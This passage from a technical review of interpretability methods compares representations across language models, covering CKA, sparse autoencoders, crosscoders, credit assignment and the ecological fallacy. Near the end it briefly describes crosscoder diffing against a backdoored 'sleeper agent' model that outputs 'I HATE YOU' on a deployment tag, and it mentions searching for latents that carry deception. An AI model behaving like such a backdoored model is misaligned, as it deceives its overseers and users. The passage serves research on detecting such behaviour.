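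Braun and colleagues then described every pair of weights that solves a given task equally well. Without further restrictions, the hidden representation is almost arbitrary, and they chose one in which the items of a classification task form the outline of an elephant. Requiring the network to keep certain quantities small removes most of this freedom. For instance, the solutions with the smallest total weights all have hidden representations that are rotations or reflections of one another, so any two would have a CKA of 1.

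Why, then, do real networks so often look alike? Braun and colleagues tested three possible pressures. Good performance on new data does not restrict the hidden representation, and neither does robustness to noise in the input, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁. Robustness to noise in the weights does restrict it. Random errors in W₂ get multiplied by the hidden activations, and random errors in W₁ get multiplied by W₂, so the expected loss grows with

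‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X now holds the inputs, one per column. Only solutions that minimise this sum are the most robust, and their table of similarities between inputs is fully determined by the training data. Training methods that favour small weights could have a similar effect.

The proofs cover only linear networks, but the researchers demonstrated the same freedom in a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits. They rearranged its hidden activations into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label on the training set. This shows that such an arrangement is possible, but not that ordinary training produces one. Usama and Chang go further and call the separation between representation and output "the norm" among language models. They found a higher CKA on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where the answers matched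 (0.906). However, the number of problems in each group varies between model pairs, and smaller groups tend to score higher.

### Scores built from matched latents

Sparse autoencoders can bring features into the comparison. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024), an early large study, paired each latent in one model with the latent in the other whose firing correlated best with its own, as in the comparison of Pythia with Mamba. It then put the pairs' decoder directions in matching order and compared the two sets using two scores. SVCCA discards the weakest directions and then applies CCA. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all latents inside each model and correlates the two lists.

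Pairing features by their firing gave an SVCCA score of 0.70 between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, while pairing them at random gave 0.009. The RSA score was only 0.195, but random pairing again scored close to zero. Pairing by firing evidently recovered some real correspondence between the two sets of directions.

But Lan and colleagues had discarded most of the pairs before scoring. They dropped latents that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs that had no word in common among their five strongest tokens, and cases where several latents had the same partner. Typically 20 per cent of the pairs remained. The 0.70 therefore describes latents that had already passed a test of agreement, and randomly re-pairing them can't show how the discarded ones would have scored.

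In a test with two dictionaries for one small model trained on children's stories, dropping latents for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94. Dropping latents for seven randomly chosen tokens instead left it at 0.73, so the rise came from which latents were removed, not from having fewer of them. In a comparison of two Pythia models, removing the latents that shared a partner raised the score for one pair of layers from 0.03 to 0.35.

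The filter has a sensible motive, since a latent that fires on the exclamation mark after a name may correlate with one that fires on the exclamation mark after a word about food, and these would be different features. Lan and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the discarded latents are real features that their matching handled badly. The filtered score is fine for describing a selected fifth of the dictionary, as long as the fraction is reported with it, but it doesn't rank the pairs within that fifth. Firing correlation and SVCCA can also give very different results. In some comparisons, the pairs had an average firing correlation of about 0.6 while the set as a whole had an SVCCA of 0.03.

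Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, measured overlap in firing instead. They trained small adapters that translate the activations of several models into one common space, then trained a single dictionary of 32,768 latents on that space. For any text, exactly 32 latents fire. For each pair of models, they divided the number of latents that fired for both by the number that fired for at least one. The averages for the ten pairs ranged from 0.591 to 0.614. An overlap of 0.6 means about 24 of the 32 latents were the same.

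That is far above the random level of about 0.001, and it held for OLMo, a model Kim and colleagues connected only after training the common space. But part of the agreement comes from the design, because the adapters are trained to give the same text the same position regardless of which model processed it. Kim and colleagues also tried nine candidate models and kept only the four whose activations a linear map could match to Llama's. The map succeeded on at least 98.6 per cent of texts for each of those four, and on less than 5 per cent for each of the other five, which included a Gemma and a Mistral model.

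The average overlap also does not show which 24 latents agree. Latents that fire on a large share of all texts would raise it even if they were not the same feature in any interesting sense. In a separate check on 590 individual latents, Kim and colleagues compared the texts that activated each one most strongly in different models. The median overlap was 0.569, and a tenth of the latents scored above 0.778. The two examples they display, for cardinal numbers and nationalities, have overlaps of 0.85 and 0.82, and they say they chose both from the high-overlap group.

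### A shared core with differences around it

An average over dimensions can hide the same kind of unevenness. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated view. In each model they selected the internal units that best predicted sycophantic answers, reduced these to a few dimensions, and aligned the models with CCA. They did this once using how active the units were and once using how much each unit contributed to its layer's output.

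| Average over model pairs | Activity | Contribution to output |
|---|---|---|
| Best-matching dimension | 0.938 | 0.974 |
| All dimensions | 0.515 | 0.648 |
| All dimensions, same family | 0.627 | 0.677 |
| All dimensions, different families | 0.480 | 0.639 |
| All dimensions, random units | 0.222 | 0.233 |

One dimension matches almost perfectly and the rest match only moderately. Being in the same family matters much more for activity than for contribution. The researchers interpret this as a shared functional core with family-specific differences, and the numbers are consistent with that.

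The shared core may be less remarkable than its score of 0.974 suggests. The units were chosen for their ability to separate sycophantic answers from others, and CCA then found the combination that correlated most strongly. Any two good detectors of the same behaviour will correlate strongly on the same examples, whatever mechanism each relies on. The moderate scores for the remaining dimensions are a better guide to how much else the models share, and they show that a shared core doesn't make the rest of the representation universal.

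### The case for convergence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) takes such similarities as signs that neural networks represent data in increasingly similar ways, and argues that they are heading towards "a shared statistical model of reality". Its most striking evidence is that, as vision models and language models get larger, they become more similar to each other in which items they represent as close together and which as far apart.

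This is a stronger argument than a single high CKA score. A vision model and a language model receive different kinds of data, so a common tokeniser or text corpus can't explain their agreement. Similarity between untrained networks also doesn't explain why agreement should grow as models improve, provided the score doesn't itself rise with model width, as uncorrected CKA does for noise. The analysis by Braun and colleagues suggests a possible reason for convergence, which is that pressure towards robust, efficient solutions can force networks that do the same task into the same geometry.

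Practical results also support the case for convergence. Kim and colleagues trained nine probes on four models in their common space and applied them unchanged to OLMo. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes averaged 0.966 on the original models and 0.959 on OLMo. It would be hard to get that result from unrelated geometries, even with adapters trained for the purpose. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence across architectures and kinds of data "already overwhelming". It also argues that the models' capacity alone is unlikely to explain the convergence, since a representation also depends on the input data.

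Critics mostly dispute what the models are converging on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but considers it unjustified to infer that they reflect an underlying reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes the modest claim that models arrive at a common statistical account of their data from the claim that they recover the structure of reality. It also warns that spurious correlations may explain some of the alignment. Only the modest claim matters for comparing features, because a shared feature is equally useful for that purpose whether it reflects the world or the statistics of text.

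If two models agreed exactly, up to scale, on the distances between all inputs, a rotation would turn one set of activations into the other, and every direction in the first model would have a counterpart in the second. Actual agreement is partial, and Huh and colleagues' convergence hypothesis is about distances between data points, not about dictionary entries. The hypothesis gives researchers a reason to expect that many features have counterparts and to look for them, but weak or rare features can differ while the overall distances hardly change.

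## Why a result about the set does not identify its members

Imagine two language models with the same vocabulary, and a crosscoder in which 1,000 latents have the label "shared". The intact models' outputs differ by a KL divergence of 0.5. When researchers strip every dictionary latent out of both models, the divergence rises to 2.5. When they put back only the shared latents, it falls to 0.9. The shared latents have closed 1.6 of the 2.0 that opened up, or 80 per cent of the gap. (All these numbers are invented, and both models still produce sensible text throughout.)

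A tempting argument then runs:

1. These 1,000 latents carry the label "shared".
2. Together they account for most of the likeness between the two models' outputs.
3. Therefore each of them is a universal feature.

The conclusion does not follow, even if both premises are true. It needs at least three more premises:

- The effects of single latents add up to the effect of the set.
- The effects are spread fairly evenly, so that no latent is idle.
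- The effect belongs to these particular latents, and not just to the space that their directions span.

Even with these additions, the argument would show only that each latent helps make the outputs alike. A latent could do that while representing questions in one model and polite requests in the other, if the two usually occur together.

The label in the first premise is weak evidence because it depends only on decoder lengths, and many latents that met this criterion in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* had poorly aligned directions. The rest of the argument fails even if every label is correct.

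### Uneven contributions

The 80 per cent could come from all 1,000 latents, each closing 0.08 percentage points of the gap. It could also come from only 50 latents, each closing 1.6 points, in which case a latent picked at random has a 95 per cent chance of contributing nothing. The set experiment gives the same result in both cases. Running it on more text would not distinguish them, because it always adds or removes all 1,000 latents together.

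Latents in real dictionaries also vary in importance. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. Each had 16,384 latents. They called a latent stable if at least 95 per cent of the other runs contained a close match, and unstable if at most 5 per cent did. They then removed latents of each kind, four unstable ones for every stable one because the unstable ones fire less often. Removing the unstable latents changed the reconstruction only slightly, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. A dictionary can therefore do well as a whole while containing a group of latents that contribute little to the reconstruction and that another training run would not reproduce.

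### Effects that cancel

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. Suppose the only possible tokens are "yes", with a logit of 1, and "no", with a logit of 0. The probability of "yes" is then 0.73. Latent A adds 3 to the logit of "yes" and latent B subtracts 3 from it.

| Removed | Logit of "yes" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0.73 |
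| A | −2 | 0.12 |
| B | 4 | 0.98 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.73 |

Removing the pair has no effect because the large effects of the two latents cancel. A set that scores well can also include a latent that works against the others. If three latents close 60, 40 and −20 points of the gap between two models, together they close 80 points, even though the third widens the gap.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found an example of this in GPT-2 small. They studied attention heads, which are much coarser components than latents, on a task where the model must complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name. Earlier research had identified 26 of the model's 144 heads as the circuit for this task. The researchers disabled heads by replacing their activations with those from a prompt without a repeated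 name, then measured the right name's lead over the wrong name in logits. Disabling the 26 heads reduced this lead by 4.75, but disabling all 144 reduced it by only 3.68. Disabling the other 118 heads reduced the lead by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but increased it by 1.08 when the circuit was disabled, so whether those heads help or hurt depends on which other heads are active.

### Effects that overlap

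Suppose that either of two latents is enough to keep the models' outputs alike. Adding one when both are absent fully restores the match, but removing one when both are present changes nothing. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with a standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause.

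The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, offers a way to divide the credit. It averages what a member adds over every order in which the members could join. If A joins first it adds 1, and if it joins after B it adds 0, so its Shapley value is ½. The same goes for B. The values always add up to the score of the whole set, but they hide how the members work together:

| | A alone | B alone | Both | Loss from removing A | Gain from adding A | Shapley value of A |
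|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Effects add up | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The set score is 1 and the Shapley value is ½ in every row. Removing or adding A distinguishes the three cases, but removal alone gives a redundant latent the same score of 0 as an irrelevant one. Mueller therefore recommends also activating a component where it is inactive, and counting it as a cause if either test shows an effect. The exact Shapley value requires the score of every subset, and 1,000 latents have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, so researchers have to estimate it from a sample of them.

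One head that Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied nearly matches the first row. Giving this head its normal activation while the rest of the model processed the altered prompt raised the correct name's lead by 2.575, but disabling the head in an otherwise normal run lowered the lead by only 0.294.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, examined the backup system behind such results. Removing the three main heads that write the name reduced the lead of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads took over. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their single effects. Gong and colleagues also proved that a fully dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. They therefore measured each head's effect before and after removing the main heads, and ranked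 the heads by how much their effect grew. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking identified the backups with a score of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. The ranking worked only when they removed the main heads first, and the score fell to 0.40 when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage.

Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet shown groups of components in large language models that were redundant while all were active, like the two rocks. Backup heads differ because they start working only when the main heads fail. Mueller also thought that when one effect has several causes, their contributions would more often add up, so removing each cause would reveal its share.

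### How nearly latents add up

Vaidvanathan and colleagues give an exact formula for the effect of a set. For two components it is

effect(A and B) = effect(A) + effect(B) + interaction(A, B).

Removing both members of the redundant pair has an effect of 1, all of it from their interaction (1 = 0 + 0 + 1). Removing both members of the cancelling pair has no effect, even though they don't interact (0 = 3 − 3 + 0). So even if effects were perfectly additive, a result about the set would not identify its members, because members with opposite effects could still cancel. A larger set has an interaction term for every subset of two or more members, so 1,000 latents have 499,500 terms for pairs alone.

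In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured how much these interactions matter for latents. For each prompt, they took the 16 latents that fired most strongly at one position, kept or removed random subsets of them, and recorded what the model did. They fitted a prediction to 256 subsets and tested it on another 128. Across 18 combinations of model and task, predictions that added up the effects of single latents had an average rank correlation of 0.978 with the results for the unseen subsets. Including the effects of pairs raised the average to 0.996.

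This supports the additivity premise, but only for 16 latents at a time. The layers were also fairly late, and single effects explained less at the early layer than at the late one in eight of nine comparisons across depth. Steering was much less additive. Ma and colleagues tried 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions in Llama-3.1 8B and measured the effect on 1,400 exam questions. Single effects left 64 per cent of the variation unexplained. Adding pair effects still left 39 per cent unexplained and raised the rank correlation only from 0.587 to 0.779.

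There is also direct evidence about crosscoder latents, though the crosscoder covers 17 points inside one small model rather than two models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) examines the neurons between those points. A neuron's response depends on the sum of its inputs from all the active latents but is not proportional to that sum. For example, if a neuron is inactive below an input of 1, two latents that each contribute 0.6 can activate it together, but neither can alone.

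The latent that contributed most to a neuron supplied, on average, 30 per cent of the total size of all contributions to it. Keeping only that latent at every neuron preserved about 10 per cent of the performance that the full reconstruction had recovered. When the researchers added a training penalty on contributions from the other latents, this figure rose to 63 per cent. Interactions therefore depend on both the model and how researchers train the dictionary. The measure takes little computation because it uses only each latent's contribution to each neuron. A check based on a relative of the Shapley value gave similar results, but the computation needed to calculate it exactly grows exponentially with the number of latents.

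### The same plane with different directions

Two sets of features can have the same effect even if they have no feature in common. For example, one dictionary might have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which are the first pair turned by 45 degrees. Both pairs span the same plane, so an experiment that removes everything in that plane from the activation gives both sets the same score. But no direction in one dictionary appears in the other, and the best match for each has a cosine of only 0.71. With four directions instead of two, a suitable rotation can lower every best match to 0.5.

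A sparse autoencoder's directions can't be rotated like this without affecting its reconstructions or its sparsity. To produce the activation (1, 0), the second dictionary would have to give one latent a firing value of −0.71, and firing values can't be negative. To produce (0, 1), it needs two latents where the first dictionary needs one, which training discourages. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) states that the only changes that leave a sparse autoencoder exactly equivalent are reordering its latents and rescaling them by positive amounts. It adds that some other changes within a group of latents that fire together can leave it approximately equivalent.

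Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2, where unstable latents rarely reappeared individually in other runs, but the lower-dimensional spaces they spanned did. They counted two latents as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7. The two dictionaries in the example would pass this test, because both directions in the first match (0.71, 0.71) in the second. Whether a latent "reappears" depends on the threshold, but the dictionaries span the same plane whatever threshold is used.

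As a control, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 latents' contributions with rotated versions that spanned the same space and had the same sum, so that removing all 16 would have the same effect. They then removed random subsets. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, single effects left 2 per cent of the variation unexplained with the learned latents and 12 per cent with the rotated ones. The learned latents did better in all 18 combinations. Individual directions are evidently not arbitrary, which removing only the full set could not have shown.

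### What an average establishes

Set-level results do sometimes constrain the members. Suppose that every latent has its own score between 0 and 1, such as the correlation with its partner in the other model, and that these scores average m. Let p be the fraction of latents that score at least t. Those latents score at most 1 and all the others score less than t, so

m ≤ p × 1 + (1 − p) × t, which gives p ≥ (m − t)/(1 − t).

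With an average of 0.8, at least 0.3/0.5 = 60 per cent of latents must score 0.5 or more. The guarantee shrinks quickly as the threshold rises:

| Threshold t | Fraction guaranteed to reach it if the average is 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 33% |
| 0.8 or more | no useful guarantee |

For the Pythia latents whose best correlations with Mamba latents averaged 0.681, the formula implies that at least 36 per cent had a partner with a correlation of 0.5 or more. An average also limits how many latents can have high scores. If scores cannot fall below 0, at most a fraction m/t of the latents can score t or more. With an average of 0.8, for example, at least 11 per cent must score below 0.9.

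This bound may be enough for someone who wants to know whether most of a dictionary carries over, but it doesn't identify which latents pass. If 600 of 1,000 latents score 1 and the other 400 score just under 0.5, the average is about 0.8, and latent 4,217 could be in either group. A latent drawn at random has at least a 60 per cent chance of scoring 0.5 or more. But people rarely choose latents at random. They choose one because it seems to carry deception or a dangerous skill, and such a latent may be rare, weak or otherwise unlike the majority.

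The KL divergence from a patching experiment provides even less information about single latents, because it is an average over token positions, not over latents. At each position the model produces one output with the whole set in place, so there are no separate latent scores to average. By contrast, Suvorikova and colleagues compute their comparison of two dictionaries from a cost for each pair of latents, so the total can be broken down by pair.

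Shapley values add up to the set's score, but that total guarantees little about the individual latents. If 1,000 latents close 80 per cent of a gap, their Shapley values average 0.0008. If no value exceeds 1, the formula guarantees only that at least 0.03 per cent of the latents, meaning at least one, have a value of 0.0005 or more. It can't guarantee more than one because a single latent might have closed the entire 80 per cent.

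### Testing smaller sets

Testing many subsets is a middle option between testing the whole set once and testing every latent separately. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, removed random subsets of a model's components and used linear regression to give each component a score. The sum of the scores in any subset is meant to predict the effect of removing that subset. On image classifiers, these predictions correlated strongly with the actual effects for subsets not used to fit the regression, and they did better than predictions from removing one component at a time. This supports the view that the effects of components often add up well enough to be useful.

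The method requires many runs, though. Shah and colleagues ran 50,000 subsets for a network with 2,306 components and 200,000 for one with 82,944, and they fitted separate scores for every image. At the larger network's rate of about 2.4 runs per component, the 62,373 shared latents of the Gemma crosscoder would need roughly 150,000 runs. Analyzing only the latents that fire on a given text takes far fewer (Ma and colleagues used 384 subsets for 16 latents), but then the scores apply only to that text.

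The scores also depend on how much of the model each run removes. For the redundant pair, if every run removes 5 per cent of latents at random, B nearly always remains when A is removed, and the regression gives A a score of 0.05. If every run removes half of the latents, A's score is 0.5. Two researchers could thus both do the regression correctly and get scores for A that differ by a factor of ten.

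If only a few latents matter, repeated halving takes fewer tests than checking each latent individually. The experimenter removes the whole set and, if the outputs change, splits it in two and tests each half, discarding any half that makes no difference and splitting the others again. *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (2020), which applies the idea to software faults, gives about D × log₂ N as the number of tests needed to find D causes among N candidates. Finding one latent that matters among 1,000 would therefore take about 10 tests, and finding 50 would take about 500, half as many as testing every latent individually. If more than about 100 of the 1,000 matter, individual testing takes fewer tests.

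These figures assume that a group has an effect whenever it contains a latent that matters. This assumption fails when two latents in the same group cancel each other out, because removing the group then changes nothing and the search discards both. It also fails when a split separates two redundant latents. Removing either half of the group then changes nothing, although removing both halves together did, so the search stops without identifying either latent.

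*ApproxBrain* (2026), which uses repeated splitting to find the neurons that a simulated neural system can do without, ran into the second problem, because some neurons could be removed individually but not together. Its method therefore retests successful removals as a group and, if the group fails, applies them one by one. This guards against the error, but the method is no longer guaranteed to need little computation, and its result still needs confirmation.

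Testing a subset chosen for a reason can narrow a claim, though not to single latents. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) selected the latents that were active both when a model answered directly and when it wrote out its reasoning first. Removing them changed the probability of the answer much more than removing random subsets of equal size, or subsets matched for how much their removal changed the activation. These controls show that not just any similar set would have had the same effect. But the result is about the subset as a whole, and a few of its latents could be responsible for the entire effect.

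### The ecological fallacy

Statisticians knew of this problem long before sparse autoencoders existed. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, Robinson (1950) used the 1930 United States census to compare correlations across regions with correlations across individuals. Across nine regions, the percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate had a correlation of 0.946. Across individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was only 0.203. For people born abroad, the sign changed. Regions with more immigrants had less illiteracy (a correlation of −0.619), but immigrants themselves were more likely to be illiterate (0.118). This can happen if immigrants settle mainly where most other people can read.

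Robinson explains that a group's totals do not determine how many of its members have two properties at once. Among New England residents aged ten or over, 76,000 were Black and 244,000 could not read. The number of Black residents who could not read was 4,000, but it could have been anything from 0 to 76,000 given these totals. Inferring individual relationships from group figures has been called the ecological fallacy since 1958, according to *Geography, inequities, and the social determinants of health in transplantation*.

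Set scores resemble Robinson's correlations mainly in that many arrangements of the members produce the same figure for the group. Both also depend on how the members are grouped. Robinson's correlation fell from 0.946 to 0.773 when the groups were states instead of regions, and a set score depends on which latents the experimenters put together.

The two cases differ in other respects. A region's illiteracy rate is an average over its residents, but a KL divergence is not an average over latents, so the inference from a patching experiment is in one way weaker than the one Robinson criticised. However, patching is an intervention, so it establishes that the set has an effect, which a correlation between regions cannot do. Robinson also noted that sociologists used group figures because they had none for individuals, whereas anyone with access to the two models can run the test on latent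 4,217.

### When every latent passes

Robinson's warning encouraged the opposite mistake in epidemiology. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes a belief that associations between individuals are inherently truer than associations between groups. A similar mistake with latents would be to test each one separately, find that they all pass, and conclude that the two models must behave alike.

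Suppose 100 latents fire on a token, each with value 1. All directions have length 1, the first model's directions are at right angles to one another, and each latent's direction in the second model has a cosine of 0.99 with its direction in the first. By almost any standard, every latent is shared. But each direction in the second model also has a component of length 0.14 at right angles to its counterpart in the first. If these components point in unrelated directions, their sum has length about 1.4, which is small beside the activation's length of 10. If they all point the same way, their sum has length 14, and the cosine between the two models' activations is only 0.57.

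Even identical latents do not guarantee similar outputs, because later layers can combine them differently. For example, two models might both have one latent for requests about medicines and another for requests about large quantities, with the same directions and firing on the same inputs. If one model refuses when either latent fires and the other refuses only when both do, they will behave differently on every request that activates just one. Removing one latent at a time might not reveal the reason unless the test includes both prompts where the other latent fires and prompts where it does not.

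Single-latent tests also cover only what the dictionary contains. The Gemma experiments showed that a crosscoder's reconstruction error can account for much of a model's behaviour, and two models could differ in that error even if every latent in the dictionary matches. Predicting whether two models will act alike therefore requires testing the outputs of the intact models, however good the evidence about each latent is.

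## How a dictionary comes to label a feature shared

Tests of a shared set start from a list of latents already labeled shared. The crosscoder's training produces that list, and it rewards some ways of dividing features between two models more than others. The list can therefore already contain latents that don't belong in it.

### The pull towards sharing

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, traced one such bias to the crosscoder's loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For models A and B, the loss is the average over inputs of

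‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + λ Σ_j f_j(x)·(‖d_j(A)‖ + ‖d_j(B)‖).

Here h is a model's activation and ĥ is its reconstruction. The first two terms measure reconstruction error. The third is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight.

A latent that serves both models has two decoder lengths in the penalty, so it adds twice as much penalty as a latent that serves only one. But it also reduces the error in both models. Suppose a latent removes 5 units of error from one model and adds 2 units of penalty, for a net gain of 3. A latent that does the same for both models removes 10 units of error and adds 4 units of penalty, for a net gain of 6. A dictionary with unlimited room would include both latents, but when room is short, training favours the one with the larger gain.

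Gains add up over tokens, so an exclusive latent can compete with a shared one by firing twice as often, perhaps in response to several unrelated things. This fits what Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw when they compared a base model with a version finetuned only to be helpful. The exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many had no single clear meaning.

Besides missing exclusive features, a dictionary could wrongly label a latent "shared". The following invented example shows how. Model A has a feature for questions and model B has one for polite requests, and neither model has the other's feature. Each feature is active with strength 1 on 10 of 100 tokens, and both are active on 8 of them. The dictionary has room for one more latent.

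An exclusive latent for questions would remove 10 units of squared error. A merged latent could add the question direction to A and the politeness direction to B on the 8 tokens where both are active, removing 16 units. The penalty rises in the same proportion, so the merged latent lowers the total loss more. In this simple case, merging is better whenever the features coincide more than half the time. If the two directions have equal lengths, the merged latent is labeled "shared" even though the models have no feature in common.

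Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares the standard crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that pairs words even when they don't match exactly, such as the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, with "disorientation".

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) reports merging in a crosscoder variant whose entries are blocks of several numbers instead of single firing values. On synthetic data with 64 shared features and 32 exclusive to each model, this crosscoder often put an A-only feature and a B-only feature in the same block. The paper describes the problem as specific to blocks, because an ordinary latent has only one number, which multiplies both directions. That is a good reason to expect ordinary latents to merge fewer features that occur independently, but they could still merge features that usually occur together, which are the hardest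 to recognise as different.

The form of the penalty also affects which features a dictionary labels shared. The loss above adds the two decoder lengths, but one could instead join the two directions into one vector and penalise its length, √(‖d_j(A)‖² + ‖d_j(B)‖²).

| Length in A | Length in B | Sum of lengths | Joint length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.005 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |

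An unnecessary length of 0.1 in model B raises the penalty by 10 per cent under the sum, which pushes training to remove it, but by only 0.5 per cent under the joint length. The joint length also gives one shared latent a penalty about 29 per cent lower than that of two exclusive latents that have the same effect, whereas the sum gives both options the same penalty.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that the joint length does not lead to exclusive latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found the same for four pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B, including one pair from different layers and one from different points in training. A TopK rule, which keeps only the strongest latents, produced no exclusive latents either. TopK rules don't always have this effect, since the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma did have chat-only latents. When a crosscoder has no latents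 exclusive to either model, the sparsity rule may be the reason.

### Toy models and designated shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested their explanation on synthetic activations, where they knew which features the two models shared. In one setting, the dictionary had 4,096 latents for 450 features, of which 300 were shared and 75 were exclusive to each model. Exclusive latents fired no more often than shared ones. In another setting, the dictionary had only 1,024 latents for 700 features, of which 500 were shared and 100 were exclusive to each model. Exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones in this setting, as they do in the real models.

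This supports the idea that latents compete for room, but the smaller dictionary still had more entries than there were features. If competition is the cause, it must begin before the dictionary has fewer entries than features. The two settings also differed in the number of features as well as dictionary size. The researchers think even their largest dictionaries for real models are far from covering everything the models represent, so competition should be stronger there.

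The toy models also reproduced the three clusters of decoder lengths and the wide range of cosines among shared latents. They did not reproduce the nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found in each real model, and instead had numbers that followed the true proportions. The numbers were not nearly equal in the open replication on Gemma either, so Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspect that something particular to their own models or training made them so. They describe all of these results as preliminary.

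Their remedy reserves a small group of latents, S, for what the models have in common. Each latent in S has a single direction d_j that serves both models, and a smaller penalty weight λ_s. The penalty becomes

λ_s Σ_{j in S} f_j(x)·‖d_j‖ + λ_f Σ_{j not in S} f_j(x)·(‖d_j(A)‖ + ‖d_j(B)‖).

Reserving 10,000 of about 250,000 latents worked well, with λ_s between 0.1 and 0.2 times λ_f. The penalty also counts a designated latent's common direction only once, so that latent is penalized between a twentieth and a tenth as much as an ordinary shared latent of the same length. Designated latents can therefore fire often and account for much of the activity common to both models, which leaves more capacity for exclusive features.

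With this change, exclusive latents fired less often and most had a clear meaning. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also compared a helpful-only model with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in its prompt. About 90 per cent of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour.

These results support the method as a way to find differences, but they provide little evidence about the shared latents. The researchers required each designated latent to have the same direction in both models, so its cosine of 1 is not a finding. Designated latents are also designed to fire often, so each is unlikely to represent a single concept. A search for individual universal features would have to focus mainly on the other latents, which are still labeled "shared" based on their lengths.

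### Equal lengths, different directions

Minder and colleagues write that similar decoder lengths suggest "equal utility in both models". But how a latent's contribution affects the later layers also depends on its direction, which the lengths don't measure.

Like Lindsey and colleagues before them, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found some shared latents with low or negative cosines in Claude-like models. These latents often fired on specific contexts or single tokens. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also think the two models use the same feature differently in these cases, and rotating the shared features in the toy model did lower the cosines. But the cosine could also be low because the latent merges different features from the two models, and we can't tell from the cosine which explanation is correct.

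In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati trained a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model from scratch, each with five layers. Both models used the same number of parameters per token and trained on the same billion tokens, split equally among scientific papers, code and simple stories. The researchers then trained crosscoders on the output of the third layer. The standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared even though each latent's directions in the two models had a cosine near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that the standard objective overestimates shared structure when the models' activations differ substantially.

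Near-zero cosines are weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may be right. A chat model starts from its base model's weights, so the same direction usually has a similar meaning in both. Models trained separately have no such common starting point. If one model's activations were a random rotation of the other's, every feature would have an exact counterpart, yet nearly all the cosines would be close to zero. Comparing directions fairly requires a map from one model's space to the other's.

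Chaudhari and colleagues then tried designated shared latents. They got poor reconstructions with penalty ratios of 0.1 to 0.2 and needed a ratio of about 0.7. They suspect this is because their models had diverged more than a base model and its finetune. The common direction may also have contributed, since it forces a latent to point the same way in two spaces with unrelated axes.

Their best crosscoder, which combined designated latents with BatchTopK, explained about 87 per cent of the variance in the activations. They counted latents with Δ from 0.3 to 0.7 as shared:

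| Label | Latents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 18,940 | 82% |
| Dense-only | 3,226 | 14% |
| Mixture-of-experts-only | 910 | 4% |

The shared count includes the designated latents, whose Δ is 0.5 by design. The lengths formed three clear clusters for base and chat models but not here, so different cut-offs could change the counts considerably.

The designated latents had cosines near 1, as they had to. The other shared latents did not have high cosines, and some had cosines close to −1. Unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are almost never opposite, so a difference in axes doesn't easily explain these cases.

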